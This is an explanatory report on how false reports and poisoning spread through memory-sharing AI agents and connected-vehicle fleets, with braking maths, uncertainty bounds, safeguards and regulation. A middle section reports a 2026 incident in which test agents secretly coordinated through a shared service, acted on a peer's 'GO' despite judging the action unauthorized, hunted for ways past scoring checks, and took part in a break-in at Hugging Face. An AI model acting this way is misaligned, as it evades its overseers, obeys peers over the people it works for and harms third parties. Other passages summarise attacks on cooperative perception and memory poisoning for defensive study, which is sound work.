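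A similar problem may affect facts. Suppose a van's unconfirmed report of a dry bridge enters a summary as "the bridge was dry". A filter would not flag that sentence, and an agent that reads it later can't tell that the claim came from one unconfirmed report. The software would have to check the report before summarizing it, while the source and the wording are still available.

### Removing a false record

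Deleting a false record may not be enough, because agents may already have drawn summaries and lessons from it. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents distilled new skills from earlier ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing everything derived from them too recovered more, but not all of it.

LinEra, a memory system in the survey, records every source that an agent could see when it wrote a summary. Deleting a source also makes every summary written with that source in view unreadable. How much is lost depends on how much each summary covers. When the agent summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and a score for answering questions from what remained fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarized four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%,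 and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. A fleet that may have to withdraw reports would do better to summarize them in small groups.

The survey recommends that every memory entry have an authenticated source and a history that auditors can trace, and that the system keep earlier versions it can restore. These measures help find and undo damage, but they would not have kept out the note in the insider study, since its author was a legitimate member of the team.

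### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

Agents can also pool findings without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared software service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

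The agents built on one another's work and sometimes tested it first. One agent suggested how to reconstruct the answers the tests checked for, and another later confirmed the method on its own task. An agent with plenty of computing budget left took over the notes from another agent with the same task and skipped an inspection the notes listed as done. METR judges that the agents together reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

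They also tended to act on requests from peers. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, and METR thinks agents may have treated such assignments as instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because an action seemed unauthorized, then went ahead after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the messages and declined to join. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

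A mistaken belief shaped much of the agents' activity. Agents had read a public paper about the test and concluded that the scoring software would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were obtained. Many agents already had the correct answer and could have submitted it, but they spent days looking for ways to get past the nonexistent check. Submitting ended an agent's run, so an agent that submitted its answer could not easily have told the others that this worked. The false report of a blocked bridge persisted for much the same reason, because it kept every car on the detour.

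The incident is strong evidence that language-model agents can adopt one another's findings quickly and on a large scale. It provides little evidence about poisoning, because the belief about scoring began as a misreading, not a lie, and neither investigation planted a known falsehood to see how many agents would accept it. There was also no comparison group of agents without the message board. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, which may have made them unusually ready to understand and trust one another. METR says it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes noticed only later.

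## How does a wrong prediction become an accident, and what limits the harm?

A false report can cause harm only once a car acts on it. In the earlier example, a dishonest peer raised the car's friction estimate for the icy bridge to 0.70. The car is now approaching at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), and a lorry has stopped at the far end.

### Braking on a false number

The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), so the car's estimate and the true value give very different results:

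- at 0.70: 20²/(2 × 0.70 × 9.81) = 29 metres
- at 0.20: 20²/(2 × 0.20 × 9.81) = 102 metres

If the car starts braking 29 metres from the lorry, it hits the lorry at 20 × √(1 − 0.20/0.70) = 16.9 metres a second, or 61 km/h. If it starts braking at 50 metres, it still hits the lorry at 51 km/h. To stop within 29 metres on the ice, it would have to be travelling at 38 km/h or less. The decisive mistake is therefore that it chose too high a speed before it saw the lorry.

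The real outcome could be worse than the formula's result. Half a second of delay before braking adds 10 metres. A 5% downhill slope reduces the usable friction coefficient by about 0.05, which lengthens the stop from 102 to 136 metres on ice, but only from 29 to 31 metres at a coefficient of 0.70. Grip also limits cornering, because the sideways acceleration *v*²/*r* on a bend of radius *r* can't exceed *μg*. At 20 metres a second, a bend with a 100-metre radius needs a coefficient of 0.41, so a car would slide off an icy one even if the road ahead were clear.

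The opposite error usually does much less harm. If a peer reports ice on a dry 200-metre bridge, the car slows to 38 km/h and takes 19 seconds to cross instead of 10.

### From a shifted position to a braking decision

A friction value affects the choice of speed almost directly, but a false position passes through several programs first. Detection software outlines each vehicle in every frame. Tracking software joins the outlines into a path and estimates the vehicle's speed, prediction software extends the path into the future, and planning software decides how to steer and brake.

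Errors can grow along this chain. In the study of slightly shifted vehicles by Zhang and colleagues, the 1.4-metre error after tracking grew to about 3 to 5 metres in the predicted path, averaged over the next two seconds. In one case, the software predicted that a vehicle at a junction would come within 0.87 metres of the victim.

Switching the victim to a predictor that the attackers had not prepared for left the errors about as large, because the tracker had already passed on a false position and speed. The attackers were much more constrained at the detection stage. Their strongest plans called for a typical path error of about 9 metres, but they achieved only about 3 because they couldn't shift the detections far enough. Limiting what a peer can change at the detection stage therefore seems more promising than refining the later stages.

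In the worst case of late braking in the driving simulator, the victim was still doing 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

### When an error bound shrinks around the wrong value

A car could protect itself by driving according to the lowest friction it considers possible, which it can get from the Gaussian process bound described earlier. With the same settings (*Γ* = 3, *w* = 0.1), the lower bound on the friction coefficient is 0.20 before any report arrives, so the car would approach slowly enough for ice. The table shows what happens when peers falsely report 0.80.

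| False reports | Standard deviation | Lowest friction the bound allows | Stopping distance at that friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 102 m |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.52 | 39 m |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.58 | 35 m |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.66 | 31 m |

A single false report is enough to remove the protection, because the variance does not depend on the reported values and so shrinks as fast for false reports as for true ones. The false reports are wrong by 0.60, far more than the limit *w* that *COIN-GP* assumes. They also violate the assumption in *Quality or Quantity?* that errors are independent and average zero.

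The reported values do affect the bound through its other factor, *β*, which gives a partial check. Suppose two honest peers have reported 0.20 and a third reports 0.80. Then *β* is about −16, but it can't be negative if the assumptions hold, so the software could detect that something is wrong.

A smaller lie has a worse effect. After the two honest reports, the bound puts the friction between 0.15 and 0.38, which includes the true value. If the third peer contradicts them by reporting 0.50, *β* falls to 0.23 and the range narrows to between 0.31 and 0.37, which excludes the true value. Engineers who use this bound should therefore also treat a *β* near zero as a warning.

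They could also choose a *w* large enough to cover lies. With *w* = 0.6, the bound is valid again, but the car no longer learns anything from reports of 0.80. The lowest friction it allows for stays at 0.20 however many of these reports arrive.

### Ranges that adjust to their own misses

*Adaptive conformal inference* needs no assumption about the size of errors. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The car predicts a range of friction values and aims for a certain share of misses, say 10%. It sets the width of the range from its past errors and a working miss rate *a*, where a lower *a* gives a wider range. After each outcome it updates

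- new *a* = old *a* + *γ*(0.10 − miss)

where *miss* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With *γ* = 0.05, a miss lowers *a* by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run share of misses near one in ten.

After *T* predictions, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

- (max(*a*₁, 1 − *a*₁) + *γ*)/(*γT*)

where *a*₁ is the starting value. If *a*₁ is 0.10, this is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 predictions. The proof uses the fact that *a* can't drift far. Below zero the range covers every possible value, so the next outcome is a hit and *a* rises. Above one the range is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and *a* falls. The total of all the updates therefore stays small, and so does the gap between actual and intended misses. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent has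 chosen.

But the guarantee covers only the average. If the bridge is icy one morning in ten, the car can be wrong every icy morning and still meet its 10% target, as long as it is right on the dry ones.

It also covers only the outcomes the car receives. If peers supply them, the method controls how often the ranges miss the peers' reports. If 5% of those reports are false, the true miss rate can be up to 5 percentage points higher than the rate the car observes, and a dishonest peer can concentrate those misses on icy mornings. If one dishonest peer supplies every outcome and always sends 0.80, the ranges will fit the reports well and may miss the true outcome on every icy morning.

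The car could accept outcomes only from its own hard braking or a trusted roadside sensor, but such outcomes are rare. After 20 of them, the formula still allows a deviation of 95 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

### Letting peers slow the car but not speed it up

Uncertainty calculations can't reliably expose a lie, so designers can limit the effect a report can have. The US Department of Transportation recommends strengthening each component and also adding system-level safeguards that keep a weakness in one connected system from spreading to others.

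One such safeguard is to use peer data only to make the car more cautious. In a simple version, the car ignores any report above its current friction estimate. After two honest reports of ice, the false report of 0.80 leaves the estimate at 0.267 instead of raising it to 0.70. The rule doesn't help if no honest car has crossed yet, because the car's own starting estimate is already 0.80.

Because readings are noisy, the rule also makes the car's estimate too low even when every peer is honest. The error grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose the bridge is dry, readings scatter around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the car uses the lowest one. The lowest of ten readings is about 0.65 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 is about 0.48.

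A peer can still do harm by lying in the cautious direction. One false report of 0.20 slows every car that accepts it, and later peers can't correct it because the rule ignores their higher readings. The warning has to expire, or a source outside the fleet has to lift it. If 1,000 cars a day each lose nine seconds on the bridge, together they lose about two and a half hours. That is probably acceptable for one bridge, but an attacker could send the same report about many roads.

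Caution can be dangerous when it means braking suddenly. If a car travelling at 72 km/h brakes hard for a vehicle that isn't there, a driver following at the same speed who needs one second to react travels 20 metres before starting to brake. A fleet could therefore let peer data trigger only gentle slowing. At 1 metre per second squared, which needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.10, a car slows from 72 to 38 km/h in 143 metres, so the warning must arrive at least that far ahead of the bridge. This restriction is more dangerous when a peer correctly reports a pedestrian hidden 30 metres ahead, because gentle braking lowers the speed only to 66 km/h in that distance.

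Zhang and colleagues didn't test this rule, but their simulator runs suggest it would have resisted the attack that delayed the victim's braking, because the victim would have trusted its own detection of a stopped vehicle over a peer's reassurance. The rule would still have allowed the needless braking, because it accepts every warning.

### Capping influence and falling back on own sensors

A cap on how far one sender can move the friction estimate limits the effect of false reports, but it also slows accurate warnings. With a cap of 0.05, the false report raises the estimate from 0.267 to only 0.317. The first accurate warning of ice, however, lowers a starting estimate of 0.80 only to 0.75, and it takes 12 cars to bring the estimate down to 0.20. A tight cap on increases and a loose one on decreases would speed up warnings but allow more false alarms. Either approach also needs certificates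 that prevent one attacker from posing as many cars.

The evidence suggests that capping the strength of shared features would help only partly. The strongest attacks by Zhang and colleagues on simulated data multiplied the attacker's feature values by two or three, which a cap could prevent. But the weaker version that often got past PoseGuard doesn't need this amplification, and an attacker who knew about the cap could probably improve that version.

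Honest cars did little to outvote the attacker. When they were nearby, the average overlap between the detected outline and the attacker's intended position fell only from 0.63 to 0.60. Adding attackers also made little difference, raising the overlap from 0.53 with one attacker to 0.62 with two and 0.64 with three. A cap that assumes several attackers must cooperate to do serious damage would therefore suit this kind of data poorly.

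A car can also ignore its peers and use only its own sensors. This removes the effect of false reports, but the car loses everything that only its peers can see. Zhang and colleagues consider a compromise in which a car discards peer data wherever its own view is good enough. They note that doing this reliably, without losing hidden objects, is still an open problem. A car's own sensors can almost never measure friction well enough before it brakes.

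Attacks that only cause errors in places the victim can't see are sometimes less urgent. Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors tend to be far away, and in their example the nearest was more than 20 metres from the victim. A slow car on a dry road can stop within that distance, but on the icy bridge 20 metres is less than a fifth of the stopping distance.

A safe fallback therefore needs a lower speed as well as fewer inputs. A car that can see 80 metres ahead and assumes a friction coefficient of 0.20 can stop within its view from at most 64 km/h, before allowing for any delay. The drawback is that the car drives more slowly than necessary on every cold morning when the road turns out to be dry.

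If the car can't continue safely, it has to stop somewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a mandatory Chinese standard published in July 2026 requires automated cars that need no human backup driver to stop in a safe area, at the roadside, or in their lane, depending on how serious the failure is. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. On an icy bridge, a car stopped in its lane would be an obstacle for the next car.

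Handing control to a remote human driver still requires trusting data. In *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem*, Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could inject false data into the video sent to the driver. Encrypting all the video could add delay, so they embed a small encrypted mark in each frame, with a sequence number, time and location. The receiver can use the mark to detect inserted frames. It protects the video during transmission, but not against errors in what the camera records.

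### Slow changes to the model, and a way back

The safeguards described so far limit how much a report can affect a car's next decision. A lie that enters a shared model can affect every car on many roads for months, so it makes sense to delay lasting changes until somebody has tested them. The fleet can still use a report of ice within seconds as a temporary estimate of road conditions, and delay only the changes to its model of how friction depends on weather. Waymo likewise restricted routes quickly in Austin and took longer to change the driving system.

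Thorough testing takes time. To be 95% confident that a new version fails in fewer than one in 1,000 situations, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours of driving or simulation, and the result applies only to the kinds of situation they tested. If a liar has corrupted predictions for freezing bridges, tests on mild days won't reveal it. During testing, the cars keep using the old model, which may also be wrong, for example because a road crew has resurfaced the bridge. The robot fleets described earlier updated their policies while they worked, so those experiments don't measure how much harm delaying updates for testing would prevent.

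When a lie gets through anyway, good records make it possible to reverse. For the bridge, the car can store two running totals, the sum of the precisions and the sum of each precision times its reported value:

| | Sum of precisions | Weighted sum | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two honest reports | 225 | 60 | 0.267 |
| After the false report | 1,225 | 860 | 0.70 |
| After removing it | 225 | 60 | 0.267 |

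The false report had a precision of 1,000 and a value of 0.80, so removing it means subtracting 1,000 from the total precision and 800 from the precision-weighted sum. This is exact as long as the filter hasn't added variance for the passage of time. If it has, the software must return to an estimate saved before the false report and process the honest reports again. To remove a false report from a neural network, the software must restore saved parameters and retrain on the original data without that report, which takes far more computing.

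Storing the reports takes little space, since a million 20-byte reports a day come to about 7 gigabytes a year. Privacy may be the greater problem, because a record of who reported what from where is also a record of people's journeys. The fleet must also keep saved versions of the model for longer than a lie typically goes unnoticed. If it takes three weeks to discover a dishonest peer and the oldest saved model is two weeks old, every saved version has been trained on the false reports.

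### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to be designed to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A similar feedback loop occurs when a fleet avoids an open bridge and then treats the empty road as proof that the bridge is closed. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

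The EU has postponed these high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 15 does not start applying directly to ordinary road vehicles on either date. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older EU laws from most of the Act, including the laws on vehicle type approval, the process by which an authority certifies a vehicle model before sale. Instead, the European Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 15 may apply directly to a cloud service or delivery robot outside type approval.

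The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles are broader. According to their text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, performance tests alone are not enough for such complex systems. Manufacturers must also document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, and must run a safety management system.

A new United Nations regulation follows the same approach, but it is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as part of the first global framework for fully autonomous driving. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the framework on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The United Nations' treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, still calls the regulation a draft and gives member countries six months to object.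 Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen to wait.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that cars must store safety-relevant data for later oversight and drive at least as well as a competent human. The stored data would help investigators reconstruct a crash on the bridge if they included the peer reports the car used.

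A parallel UN text, the Global Technical Regulation, is for countries that certify vehicles differently. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it contains similar duties, including tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, asked for public comments on the draft, including how it might relate to future domestic action, to help form the US position.

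According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a separate document on AI in vehicle safety systems, regulated systems do not train incrementally on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before releasing it under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software updates. This is the delayed release described above, and it would rule out a fleet whose driving model changes after every report.

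It would not stop the false report about the bridge. That report changes a friction estimate but not the software or its parameters, so there is no new version to validate. Under the new UN approach, protection against such a report depends on whether the manufacturer's safety case covers wrong or dishonest peers and whether the authority asks about them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives manufacturers guidance on building that kind of argument for AI in road vehicles. It covers training data selection, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation, and complements older standards on electronic faults and on functions that perform poorly without any fault. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard, and manufacturers have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it.
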